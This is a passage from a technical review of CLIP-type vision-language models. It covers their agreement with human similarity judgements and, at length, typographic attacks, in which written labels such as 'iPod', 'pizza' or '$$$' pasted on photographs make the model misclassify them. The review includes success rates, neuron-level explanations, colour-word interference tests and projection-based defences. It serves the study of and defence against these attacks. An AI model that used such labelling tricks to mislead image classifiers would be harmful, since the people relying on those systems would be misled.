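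A larger set of tests was less favourable to CLIP-type models. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, showed people three photographs at a time and asked which was the odd one out. To determine a model's choice, they took the dot product of its outputs for each pair of images and picked the image left out of the pair with the highest value. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

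The Levels dataset records choices that 473 people made about sets of three ImageNet photographs. In the coarse test, the three photographs came from three different categories, so people had to decide which two were most closely related. In the fine test, all three came from the same category. In the class-boundary test, two came from one category and the third from another.

These tests used SigLIP as the CLIP-type model. It learns from image-text pairs as CLIP does, but scores each pair separately instead of using a softmax. The table shows the percentage of choices that agreed with the majority of people, before and after the retraining described below. All four models are vision transformers of the same size.

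| Model | Learned from | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Images and text | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| DINO | Images alone | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| One person compared with the others | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

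Before retraining, SigLIP did worse than both DINO models in all three tests, so learning from captions does not guarantee a better match with people than learning from images alone. This doesn't directly contradict the result for CLIP and MoCo, which involved different models and a different measure. Results on other datasets were mixed. On one set of similarity ratings for objects from different categories, SigLIP's RSA correlation with people was 0.39, compared with 0.30 for DINO and 0.48 for DINOv2.

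The class-boundary test shows why category clusters are weak evidence for an effect of language. On this test, a larger vision transformer trained only on ImageNet labels agreed with people 93.7 per cent of the time, more than any other model before retraining. On the coarse test it agreed with them 35.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. It clustered images by category very well, but the distances between its clusters had almost no relation to people's judgements. The class-boundary test favoured such models because they had trained on the labels of the same dataset. Kreiman's small label-trained network also formed category clusters.

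In a revised version of their paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model that takes images and answers in words. It agreed with people on 61.3 per cent of coarse choices, the same share of fine choices, and 89.9 per cent of class-boundary choices. It did better than SigLIP in every test, although they gave Gemini the question in words and did not use its internal distances directly in the scoring.

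### Retraining on human-like judgements

Retraining directly on human choices usually made the models worse at learning new categories from a single example, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first built a "teacher" model that imitated people's choices. They took a larger SigLIP model, left its weights unchanged, and fitted a linear map from its outputs to a new space, using the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people in the THINGS dataset. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, close to the estimated maximum of 66.7 per cent.

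The team then sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's outputs. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For photographs $i$, $j$ and $k$, the teacher gave the probability that $i$ and $j$ belong together:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the dot product of the teacher's outputs for $i$ and $j$. The other models learned to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

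Retraining improved results most on the coarse test. The label-trained ViT-B had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and retraining moved them closer to other animals. The retrained models agreed with the majority more often than an individual person did. A majority vote cancels out some of the individual differences that affect a single person's answers, so this doesn't mean the models are better than people at judging similarity.

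As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not learned from human choices. SigLIP reached only 51.7 per cent on the coarse test, compared with 68.5 per cent with the human-trained teacher, so most of its improvement depended on the human data. The label-trained ViT-B reached 56.2 per cent, so well over half of its improvement came from copying how the teacher already organised images.

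Fitting a linear map to the human choices, without retraining the model, raised SigLIP's coarse score to 68.2 per cent, almost as high as full retraining did. SigLIP therefore already contained most of the information needed to group photographs as people do, but its ordinary distances did not reflect it. This may be because CLIP-type training never compares images with each other. The same kind of map brought DINOv2 to 66.1 per cent, so a model can learn most of this information without captions. The label-trained ViT-B reached only 41.0 per cent.

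### The same pictures with and without captions

To isolate the effect of captions, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images, using the same vision transformer design. A linear probe classified ImageNet pictures about equally well from either model, with 65.8 per cent accuracy for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO.

The researchers then looked for pairs of images that one model placed close together (a cosine above 0.8) and the other far apart (below 0.5). The pairs CLIP placed close together tended to share a type of object or the same written text, even when their styles differed, while DINO's tended to share colours and styles. This is good evidence that CLIP's training shifts the grouping towards meaning, since neither the pictures nor the design can explain the difference. But the comparison covers only the pairs on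 which the models disagreed most, and Liu and colleagues did not ask people to judge those pairs.

The benefit also depended on the subject. Probes on CLIP were much better than probes on DINO at telling car models apart (74.7 against 54.1 per cent) and better with bird species (52.3 against 43.0), but slightly worse with flowers (78.7 against 80.7). Captions may help most with subjects whose specific names people tend to include in them.

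In *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical brain activity from 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults as they looked at 48 pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts. CLIP matched the activity of the eight-year-olds, while models trained without captions matched people better at later ages. After the team removed what a vision transformer trained on labels explained, CLIP still had a correlation of 0.12 with the eight-year-olds' activity.

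CLIP also retained some extra match with the children when the team compared it with SimCLR, an image-only model with the same design and training data. This analysis was exploratory, and Bersch and colleagues say they cannot attribute the difference to language specifically, because the two training tasks differ in other ways. Removing the structure due to the four categories and the division between animate and inanimate things greatly reduced CLIP's match with the brain. Much of that match was therefore the kind Model C would also have.

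People's judgements of image similarity may depend heavily on what can be put into words. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, gave image captions, without the images, to language models trained only on text. The caption embeddings matched people's judgements better than the outputs of vision-only models did. A vision model trained to match captions therefore has an advantage in such tests, even if it has learned little more than what a caption would mention.

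### Groups that people would not form

A model can match people on one kind of similarity but not another. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) tested how different two colours must be before a model separates them, and compared the results with human thresholds. The best model's range overlapped with the human range by only about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image-only models generally came closest, while models trained with language were at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

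CLIP can also form clusters that look meaningful from details that people hardly see. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, embedded human and AI-generated paintings and found the directions along which the embeddings varied most. The two kinds of painting largely separated along these directions, although he had not trained anything to tell them apart. The separation persisted when he cropped the pictures, shrank them or removed their colour.

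These clusters alone may not show that CLIP has a concept of human authorship. Asperti tested what affects a picture's position along the main direction by changing the pixels of AI-generated pictures. In one case, changes that were almost invisible to people, at most 4.4 per cent of the pixel range, moved a picture from 0.03 to 0.43 along that direction, a large part of the spread between the two groups.

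## Objects misread because of a written label

Asperti shifted pictures in CLIP's embedding space with changes that people could hardly see, whereas typographic attacks use visible text. In March 2021, OpenAI stuck a label saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Goh and colleagues put false written labels on several other common objects, which often changed CLIP's classification.

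An attacker can carry out a typographic attack with just pen and paper, without access to the model. Researchers already knew of stickers that make a vision model mistake an object for a toaster, but someone has to design those stickers on a computer.

### How a label changes the answer

Suppose an "iPod" label in the earlier invented example lowers the picture's cosine similarity with the apple prompt to 0.26, raises its similarity with the iPod prompt to 0.29, and doesn't change its similarity with the pear prompt.

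| Prompt | Cosine without label | Cosine with label | Probability without label | Probability with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of an apple. | 0.28 | 0.26 | 95.2% | 4.7% |
| A photo of a pear. | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| A photo of an iPod. | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.03% | 93.6% |

The picture still matches the apple prompt almost as well as before. That prompt's probability falls sharply because the iPod prompt now scores slightly higher and CLIP multiplies the difference by 100. Without the iPod prompt, apple would again rank first, with a probability of 73 per cent. CLIP can therefore be confidently wrong even when the embedding still represents the apple.

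Prompts that mention the written word can help for the same reason. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, cite earlier work in which such prompts made the attacks less effective.

### The same word in eight places

A few labelled objects can't show how often the attack works, so Goh and colleagues automated it. They wrote a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, always in the same places and lettering style. An attack succeeded if it made the target category the model's top answer. Images that the model had already put in that category did not count.

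In one example, the model correctly labelled a photograph of a Chihuahua, with "Chihuahua" as its top answer at 17.5 per cent probability. After the team wrote "pizza" on the photograph eight times, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7 per cent and that of "Chihuahua" was 1.5 per cent.

The success rates below are for RN50x4, the model whose individual neurons the team had studied. Before the attack, the team's linear probe classified 74.2 per cent of the images correctly.

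| Target category | Written text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates don't apply directly to zero-shot classification. But Chelsea Voss, who investigated the attacks for the team, confirmed that the attacks also work in that setting, and the apple example was zero-shot.

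The team found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text, and "shark", "pizza" and "iPod" by searching ImageNet's category names for short ones that worked well as attacks. Because the words were not chosen at random, the results show how much a well-chosen word can mislead the model. An average word would probably have less effect.

The scoring may also have made some attacks look weaker than they were. ImageNet has categories for other sharks and other breeds of cat. If "meow" made the model label a picture of a lorry as a Persian cat, the team would have counted the attack as a failure, even though it had worked in a sense.

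Qraitem and colleagues point out that written text can cause mistakes simply by covering part of the object, which earlier tests overlooked. This effect can't explain much of Goh's result, because covering parts of a dog might make it harder to recognise but wouldn't make it look like a piggy bank in particular.

Correct labels also have a strong effect. *Pixels still beat text* tested CLIP on pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with and without pasted images of category names handwritten on paper. CLIP classified 87.37 per cent of the test pictures correctly without labels, and all of them when each had the right label.

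### The finance neuron

OpenAI used neuron 1330, which it called the finance neuron, to explain the piggy bank attack. The neuron responds to pictures of piggy banks, the written text "$$$", and the words "price" and "cheap".

If the linear probe gives the finance neuron a positive weight for piggy banks, anything that activates the neuron raises the score for that category. A piggy bank and a row of dollar signs can both activate it, and the probe receives only the activation, not its cause. Zero-shot classification has the same weakness because the prompt also gives each neuron a weight, as in the emotion sums.

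OpenAI called such errors "fallacies of abstraction". In one of its examples, the model classified a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were added to the image. Vice's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* reports the same error with a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling. These things have nothing in common that would suggest a piggy bank, so the dollar signs must have caused the errors.

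The team chose the text by looking at what activated neuron 1330, and the attack worked, which supports the explanation. But writing "$$$" on a picture changes the activations of many neurons at once, so the attack can't show how much of the effect passes through that neuron.

The neuron behind the "trash" attack responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but also to necklaces. It can't determine the answer alone, so other neurons must help distinguish a bin from a necklace. Ablation tests more directly which components matter, and *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) applies it to attention heads.

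### Category names and associated words

The iPod label and the dollar signs may work for different reasons. In the zero-shot test on the apple, the word "iPod" appears both in the picture and in one of the prompts, so CLIP could match the two by spelling alone, without connecting either to a music player.

A linear probe has no prompts, but it may still have learned a written word that appears in its training photographs. A picture of an iPod may show the name on the device, and a bin may have "trash" written on it. If these words mislead the probe, that is therefore weak evidence that CLIP connects a word with the thing it stands for.

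"Meow" and "$$$" are better evidence. "Meow" doesn't appear in the name "Siamese cat", and few photographs of cats have it written on them. "$$$" contains no letters, so it can't match the spelling of "piggy bank". Both attacks must rely on something CLIP learned to associate with the target. They had the lowest success rates of the four but still changed the answer for more than a third of the images.

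Qraitem and colleagues searched for misleading text more systematically. They collected images containing text or logos from a large set of captioned images and removed any text that exactly matched a category name. They then pasted the rest onto pictures from other categories and ranked them by how often they produced the target answer.

| Target answer | Similar spelling | Possible association |
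|---|---|---|
| Senior | senors | Retirement |
| Japan | J^P^N | katsu |
| Brown hair | cRown | DARK |

Misspellings of the category name and strings that looked like it were common among the most effective texts. Words related in meaning but not spelling also worked, such as "retirement" for "senior" and "katsu", a Japanese dish, for Japan. Some logos without text also misled the models. Brown logos pushed the answer towards brown hair, and logos in the red and white of the Japanese flag pushed it towards Japan. A word that resembles the category name may mislead CLIP-type models through both its spelling and its associations.

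### Naming the colour of the ink

Goh and colleagues compared typographic attacks with the Stroop effect, which the psychologist J. R. Stroop reported in 1935. When people have to name the ink colour of a printed word, they are slower and make more mistakes if the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, than if the word and the ink match.

Goh and colleagues showed CLIP pictures of this kind, using prompts that began "my favorite word, written in the color" and ended with the name of a colour. CLIP made a very large number of errors.

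Two later studies measured the effect with colour words. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) found that, for words on a white background, CLIP chose the colour of the ink 16.7 per cent of the time and the colour named by the word 81.1 per cent. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used ten colour words in ten inks. In the 90 pictures where the word named a different colour from the ink, CLIP identified the word 97.8 per cent of the time and the ink 20.0 per cent. SigLIP-2, a newer CLIP-type model, identified every word but only 5.6 per cent of the inks.

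The wording of the prompt doesn't explain these errors. Arias and colleagues tried five prompts, including the one from 2021, on pictures with coloured backgrounds, and CLIP never chose the ink colour more than 2.4 per cent of the time. Even with the prompt "The color of the background is", it chose the written colour for 59.6 per cent of the pictures.

CLIP can also recognise colours when there is no text. When shown a coloured shape on a background of another colour, it named the shape's colour correctly 83.4 per cent of the time, provided neither colour was black, white or grey.

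The likeness to people taking a Stroop test is limited. A person can take longer and still name the right ink color, whereas CLIP processes every image in the same number of steps. People can also try to ignore the word when told to, but CLIP can't, because its image encoder never receives the prompt.

CLIP's errors also don't depend on the word having a meaning. When Teker and colleagues wrote the nonsense word "zarp" in each of the ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours, CLIP chose it every time. When they instead replaced the colour words with scrambled ones, such as "GRIV", CLIP chose the right ink for about 78 per cent of the pictures.

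The scrambled words probably caused few errors because none of the prompts contained them. When a prompt did contain the same letters as the picture, CLIP chose that prompt, even though the letters don't name a real colour. The iPod attack on the apple could work the same way, since one of the prompts contains the word on the label.

Teker and colleagues also looked for the source of the imbalance in CLIP's image embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of pictures that showed the same word, and separately those of pictures that had the same ink. To change "red" to "blue" in an embedding, they subtracted the average for "red" and added the average for "blue":

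$$\mathbf{E}'=\mathbf{E}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{red}}+\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{blue}}$$

They made this change only in the entries of the embedding that stayed most consistent across pictures of the same word or ink. An edit counted as successful if the embedding then matched the new prompt better than the old one. Every edit to the word succeeded, but only 36.7 per cent of edits to the ink did.

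Changing the word also altered the embedding about twice as much, on average, as changing the ink, so the written word seems to have the stronger effect. Teker and colleagues caution that their method may miss information about the ink if that information is spread more widely across the embedding.

### When the object still wins

In the same month as OpenAI's announcement, Noever and Noever (2021) tried many variations of the attack in *Reading Isn't Believing* and concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later". The phrase is a metaphor, since the image encoder processes the letters and the object together.

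CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98 per cent confidence. The label "beetle" also made it answer "bee", which was one of the available categories. Noever and Noever treat this as a near match in meaning, but "beetle" also begins with the letters "bee", so the example doesn't show whether meaning or spelling caused the error.

In other cases the label did not change CLIP's answer. When Noever and Noever wrote "bike" in small letters on a picture of a Model T car, CLIP became less confident but kept its answer. The larger labels "mountain bike" and "oxcart" changed it. CLIP identified a crossword full of other words as "meat loaf" only when that phrase was written large enough to stand out. In another test, black letters changed the answer but red ones did not. CLIP also recognised some street signs as signs despite the words on them.

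Noever and Noever made these examples by hand and give no success rates, so the examples show that these attacks can work but not how often they do. *SCAM* (2025) later tested the attacks on real photographs.

Controlled tests by Teker and colleagues support the idea that legibility matters. As they reduced the contrast between the letters and the background, the share of pictures for which CLIP favoured the word fell from 87.8 to 67.8 per cent. When the letters matched the background colour, CLIP always favoured the colour. In more realistic generated pictures, CLIP favoured the word on a red sign that said "EXIT" but the colour on a green sign that said "STOP".

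The label is part of the picture, so it can only affect CLIP's image encoder. Noever and Noever, however, attribute the errors to the text encoder dominating the image encoder.

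## Whether a word and a picture share one representation

Goh and colleagues traced typographic attacks to neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name. If the whole image encoder worked like those neurons, a picture of the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog would have similar embeddings. But the attacks would also work if CLIP represented words and things separately and gave more weight to the words.

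Two studies from 2022 tried to determine whether a word and a picture share one representation. In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues concluded that the image encoder has no common representation of words and pictures. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau found that CLIP could match photographs with images of the words for what they showed, but that its ability to read was largely separable from its ability to recognise things.

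### Picture-word interference in people

Lemesle and colleagues borrowed their test, picture-word interference, from psychology. In the original experiment, a person has to name a picture while ignoring a word written across it. People name a picture of a dog fastest when the word is "dog". They are slower when it is "cat" than when it is a meaningless string such as "XXXXX", according to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production*.

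The extra delay from related words is small but reliable. *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference* (Bürki, Elbuy and colleagues, 2020) pooled up to 105 experiments and estimated it at 21 milliseconds, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 18 to 24.

Psychologists disagree about the stage at which the delay arises, but most accounts assume that written words and pictures activate the same store of meanings. The word "cat" then activates a meaning close to the one the picture of the dog activates, so the person needs longer to choose between them. Lemesle and colleagues reasoned that if CLIP had such a shared store, related words should mislead it more than unrelated ones.

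### Broad and specific words on 274 photographs

The team started with 274 photographs from earlier brain-recording experiments. They chose 12 broad category words, such as "animal", and 138 specific ones, such as "dog", and wrote each word on each photograph, which gave 41,100 pictures. The words were red with a white outline, centred, and small enough to leave most of the object visible.

CLIP then classified every picture twice, once with the 12 broad words as labels and once with the 138 specific ones. The team counted a label as switched if it differed from the one CLIP gave the same photograph without a written word, whether or not that first label was right. They also counted how often the new label fitted the written word, as "animal" fits "dog".

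| Labels CLIP chose from | Word on the picture | Labels switched | Switched labels that fitted the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.77% | 99.28% |
| Specific | Broad | 41.24% | 45.70% |
| Broad | Specific | 28.29% | 36.30% |
| Specific | Specific | 73.97% | 93.49% |

In the first and last rows, the written word is one of the possible labels. CLIP classifies a chair with "animal" written on it as an animal, and a chair with "dog" written on it as a dog. It can make these errors by matching the letters on the object to those in the label, as with the apple that had "iPod" written on it.

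Spelling doesn't explain the other two rows as easily. When the word on the chair is "dog" and CLIP has to choose between "furniture", "animal" and ten other broad categories, no prompt contains the word "dog", so a switch to "animal" requires some link between the word and its category. If the switched labels had been spread evenly over the other 11 categories, only about 9 per cent would have matched the word's category, but Lemesle and colleagues found that 36.30 per cent did. CLIP therefore picks up some of a written word's meaning.

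Still, most of the switches in these two rows were to labels that did not fit the word. Some may have happened because the letters covered part of the object or made the picture unusual. Lemesle and colleagues compared the word "animal", which switched 57.66 per cent of labels, with three meaningless strings. Two invented words, "atipol" and "alipil", switched 26.64 and 28.46 per cent, and the random string "mzwxnmsczp" switched 18.25 per cent. A switching rate of 28 per cent is therefore little evidence that a word's meaning had an effect, unless one also looks at the new labels.

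### Related words did not mislead CLIP more often

Lemesle and colleagues measured how closely each word was related to its picture using Word2Vec, a language model that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. They calculated the cosine similarity between the written word's vector and the vector of the label CLIP had given the photograph without a word. Then they compared the similarities for pictures whose label had switched with those for pictures whose label had not.

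The two groups had similar distributions in all four conditions. On this measure, writing "cat" on a picture of a dog was no more likely to change the image's label than writing an unrelated word. The result was the same for six CLIP image encoders, which included both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Similar spelling between the label and the written word also made no difference.

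Lemesle and colleagues took this as evidence against a shared representation. They explained the meaningful switches by suggesting that the image encoder could represent the written word "dog" and a picture of a dog differently, while both match the text encoder's representation of the prompt "a photo of an animal". This is geometrically possible because a good match between an image and a prompt has a cosine of only about 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, so two images can match the same prompt and still be far apart.

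However, a shared representation does not have to produce more switching for related words. Suppose that CLIP did represent words and pictures in the same way, and that the embedding of a dog with "cat" written on it was a simple sum, $a\mathbf{d}+b\mathbf{c}$. Here $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are the embeddings of the prompts for dog and cat, $a$ is the strength of the picture and $b$ the strength of the word. If the cosine similarity of the two prompts is $s$, the difference between their scores is proportional to

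$$(as+b)-(a+bs)=(b-a)(1-s)$$

When the word is stronger than the picture, cat wins for any value of $s$. A higher similarity narrows the margin but does not change the winner. Psychologists usually measure response time, which can be longer in people when the margin is narrow, whereas a switching rate records only the winner.

This sum is much simpler than the real encoder. If the scores were noisy, labels with narrow margins would switch more often, and similarity could raise or lower the switching rate depending on which of the two effects was stronger. Lemesle and colleagues found that CLIP had been less confident about the pictures whose labels switched, especially when the word and the labels were at different levels. The lack of an effect from relatedness is therefore some, but not strong, evidence against a shared representation.

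The comparison with people also depends on the task. *Cumulative semantic interference is blind to morphological complexity* describes an experiment in which related items slowed people down when they named pictures but helped when they classified them. The pictures had no written words on them. CLIP chooses from a fixed list of labels, which may be closer to classifying than to naming.

A later study with a different measure did find that similarity matters. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) wrote 579 one-word category names on 30,940 ImageNet photographs that an open-source version of CLIP had classified correctly. They measured similarity as the cosine between CLIP's image embedding of the photograph and its text embedding of the word. The higher this cosine was, the more often the attack succeeded. Choosing words with a high cosine raised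 the success rate by 21 per cent compared with random pairing.

Word2Vec measures how similarly people use two words, whereas Wang and colleagues measured how close CLIP already was to giving the wrong answer. A word whose prompt already scores well needs only a small increase to become CLIP's answer. They point out that this closeness need not reflect similar meaning, because CLIP may confuse two categories for other reasons. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Lemesle's.

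### The same word on every photograph

Lemesle and colleagues also applied representational similarity analysis to the image encoder. They used 156 of the photographs, which showed faces, bodies, animals, objects and scenes, and calculated the cosine dissimilarity of every pair. For comparison, they did the same with VGG-19 and ResNet-152, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels without captions.

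When the photographs had no words on them, all three networks showed clusters that matched the broad categories. The clusters in CLIP are therefore not evidence that language organised them.

The team then wrote "animal" on all 156 photographs. CLIP's embeddings became more similar to each other overall, as one would expect if the word had a strong effect. But the clusters stayed the same, and writing "person" instead produced almost the same matrix. If CLIP represented the word "animal" as it represents pictures of animals, the word should have affected the animal photographs differently from the rest. Photographs with "animal" written on them also did not become especially similar to unlabelled photographs of animals.

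This is the more direct of the two tests, and it makes it unlikely that words and pictures have the same representation. It is less suited to detecting a small common part. The embedding of a photograph with a word on it can be written roughly as

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{labelled}}\approx\mathbf{x}_{\text{photo}}+\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{m}_{\text{word}}$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ is the change that any written text causes and $\mathbf{m}_{\text{word}}$ is the change specific to the word. Since $\mathbf{t}$ is the same for "animal" and "person", it makes the two matrices alike. If only a small part of $\mathbf{m}_{\text{word}}$ points towards pictures of animals, its effect would be hard to see in a matrix of 156 by 156 shaded squares. Lemesle and colleagues describe the matrices but give no estimate of how small an effect they could have detected.

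There was one sign that more than the presence of letters mattered. Nonsense words changed the matrices less than real words did.

The Flowers Team, the research group behind the study, warned in a blog post against concluding that people and CLIP share a mechanism just because words on pictures mislead both. A model that merely favoured text over everything else would make such errors too.

### Telling CLIP about the word

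When a picture shows a chair with "dog" written on it, the prompt "a photo of a dog" is ambiguous because it could also describe the written word. Lemesle and colleagues therefore tried seven other prompts. Three asked for the object in the picture, three asked for the written word, and one named the written word but asked for the object. The table compares the switching rates for the standard prompt and one prompt of each kind, where X stands for the label.

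| Prompt | Broad labels, broad word | Specific labels, broad word | Broad labels, specific word | Specific labels, specific word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a X" | 92.77% | 41.24% | 28.29% | 73.97% |
| Mentions a red word and asks for the object | 87.69% | 44.16% | 29.64% | 66.23% |
| "a text that says X" | 96.78% | 52.50% | 54.58% | 88.22% |
| Names the written word and asks for the object | 34.34% | 35.33% | 31.04% | 34.92% |

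Asking for the object helped only a little. Mentioning a red word on the picture, without naming it, still left 66 to 88 per cent of labels switched in the two conditions where the word was also a possible label.

Naming the word worked much better in those conditions. If a chair has "dog" written on it, each prompt describes the picture as containing the word "dog", then names a different object. All the prompts match the letters, so the prompt for dog loses most of its advantage. The defence requires a person or another program to read the word first.

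More than 30 per cent of the labels still switched in every condition. The rates were nearly the same in all four, so the remaining switches had little to do with whether the word appeared among the labels. Some may result from the general disturbance that nonsense strings also cause. In the third condition, the rate was slightly higher when the prompt named the word than with the standard prompt.

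### Matching photographs with pictures of words

Materzyńska and colleagues compared written words with photographs without using the text encoder. They made a picture of each category's name on a white background and passed it through the image encoder. They then assigned each photograph to the category whose written name had the embedding most similar to the photograph's. They used ImageNet and Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories, such as playgrounds.

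| How CLIP chose the category | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph compared with prompts | 37.25% | 56.72% |
| Photograph compared with pictures of the names | 15.58% | 10.58% |
| Random guessing | 0.27% | 0.10% |

When images of written class names replaced text prompts, CLIP was right about 58 times as often as chance on Places365 and 106 times as often on ImageNet, although its training never compares two images. It was still much less accurate than with ordinary prompts.

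Some of the matches might have come from writing in the photographs. A photograph of a bakery may include a sign with the word "bakery" on it, and the encoder could match the letters on the sign with the letters in the other picture. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned to connect written words with things from such signs and from product labels.

The test picks up weak links more easily than Lemesle's matrices do, because it compares each photograph $\mathbf{p}$ only with pictures of words. If the embedding of each picture of a word is again a common part $\mathbf{t}$ plus a part specific to the word, then

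$$\mathbf{p}\cdot(\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{m}_{\text{word}})=\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{m}_{\text{word}}$$

The first term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect which word ranks first. A photograph of a playground may be much closer to every other photograph than to any picture of a word and still be slightly closer to "playground" than to "kitchen".

### Reading strings that mean nothing

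A second experiment tested whether CLIP can read strings that aren't real words. Materzyńska and colleagues made pictures of 20,000 real words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. For each picture, CLIP had to find the matching string among 20,000, this time using the text encoder as well.

CLIP found the right real word for 76.38 per cent of the pictures and the right nonsense string for 61.77 per cent. Random guessing would succeed once in 20,000 times. CLIP had almost certainly never seen most of these strings, so it must recognise letters and their order to some extent, not just the overall look of familiar words. Teker and colleagues' result with "zarp", which CLIP accepted as the name of a colour, depends on the same ability.

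Real words were easier, which could be because CLIP has seen them before or because their meaning helps.

### Separating spelling from sight

If CLIP reads letters without understanding them, the information about letters might occupy its own part of the embedding. Materzyńska and colleagues looked for that part with an orthogonal projection. The embeddings of the model they used have 512 entries. A projection multiplies an embedding $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix $W$ to give a shorter vector:

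$$\mathbf{z}=W\mathbf{x},\qquad WW^{\top}\approx I$$

The condition on the right means that the rows of $W$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The projection therefore keeps some directions of the embedding space and drops the rest, without stretching what it keeps. CLIP itself stays unchanged.

The team trained two kinds of projection on ImageNet photographs, pictures of words, and photographs with words added. Half of the added words were nonsense strings. The "learn to spell" projection brought each picture of a word close to the text encoder's embedding of the same string, and each photograph with an added word close to that word. It also pushed photographs away from the names of their categories. The "forget to spell" projection did the opposite, so that a photograph with an added word stayed close to the original photograph and its category.

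To find out how many dimensions spelling needs, the researchers first trained projections of different sizes only to match pictures of words with strings. Accuracy on nonsense strings was highest, at 87.58 per cent, with 64 dimensions, an eighth of the embedding's 512. Using all 512 made the matching worse, reducing accuracy to 61.88 per cent.

In those 64 dimensions, CLIP classified only 0.99 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. This is good evidence of separation, because the projection was trained without photographs. Any projection that drops seven-eighths of the dimensions would lose some accuracy, but this one lost almost all of it. Still, 0.99 per cent is about ten times chance, which is consistent with a slight overlap between the directions for spelling and those for things.

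The final projections combined several of the training goals. In the table, "reading" means finding the right string for a picture of a word.

| Test | Original CLIP | Learn to spell, 64 dimensions | Forget to spell, 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Classifying photographs with added words | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
| Reading real words | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
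| Reading nonsense strings | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |

The "forget to spell" projection almost eliminated the model's ability to read and kept most of its ability to classify photographs. An added word lowered the original model's accuracy by 23.7 percentage points and the projected model's by 9.8. The projection also lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on photographs without added words. On these figures, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 46 per cent of the pictures carried misleading words.

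The loss on clean photographs has at least two possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. Some of the dropped directions may have served both reading and recognition. Or the projection may have discarded useful visual information that reading doesn't use, since it removed half of the 512 dimensions and reading needs only 64.

The benefit was larger on real typographic attacks. The team took 180 photographs of 20 objects with handwritten labels, using eight different labels. CLIP named the right object in 49.4 per cent of the photographs, and the projection raised this to 77.2 per cent, although it had been trained only on text added by computer.

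Materzyńska and colleagues also used CLIP to guide an image generator, which adjusts a picture until its embedding matches the prompt's. With the original model, the generator sometimes drew the prompt's letters into the picture. With the "forget to spell" projection, the pictures usually had no legible words but still showed what the prompt described, so the projection preserved much of the visual meaning.

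### A small common part

Materzyńska and colleagues cite Lemesle's conclusion as consistent with their own, even though their image encoder matched words with photographs far above chance. The conclusion and the matching result can both be right if the representations of a word and the thing it names are mostly different but have a small part in common. A more recent experiment measured how large that part is.

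Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, wrote 200 ImageNet category names on 96 photographs that contained no text. For each name, they took the image encoder's output for each photograph with the name on it and subtracted the output for the same photograph with scrambled lettering. They averaged these differences over the 96 photographs, then subtracted the average over all 200 names, which removes the common change $\mathbf{t}$ and leaves what is specific to the word. They also averaged the outputs for the photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and subtracted the overall average.

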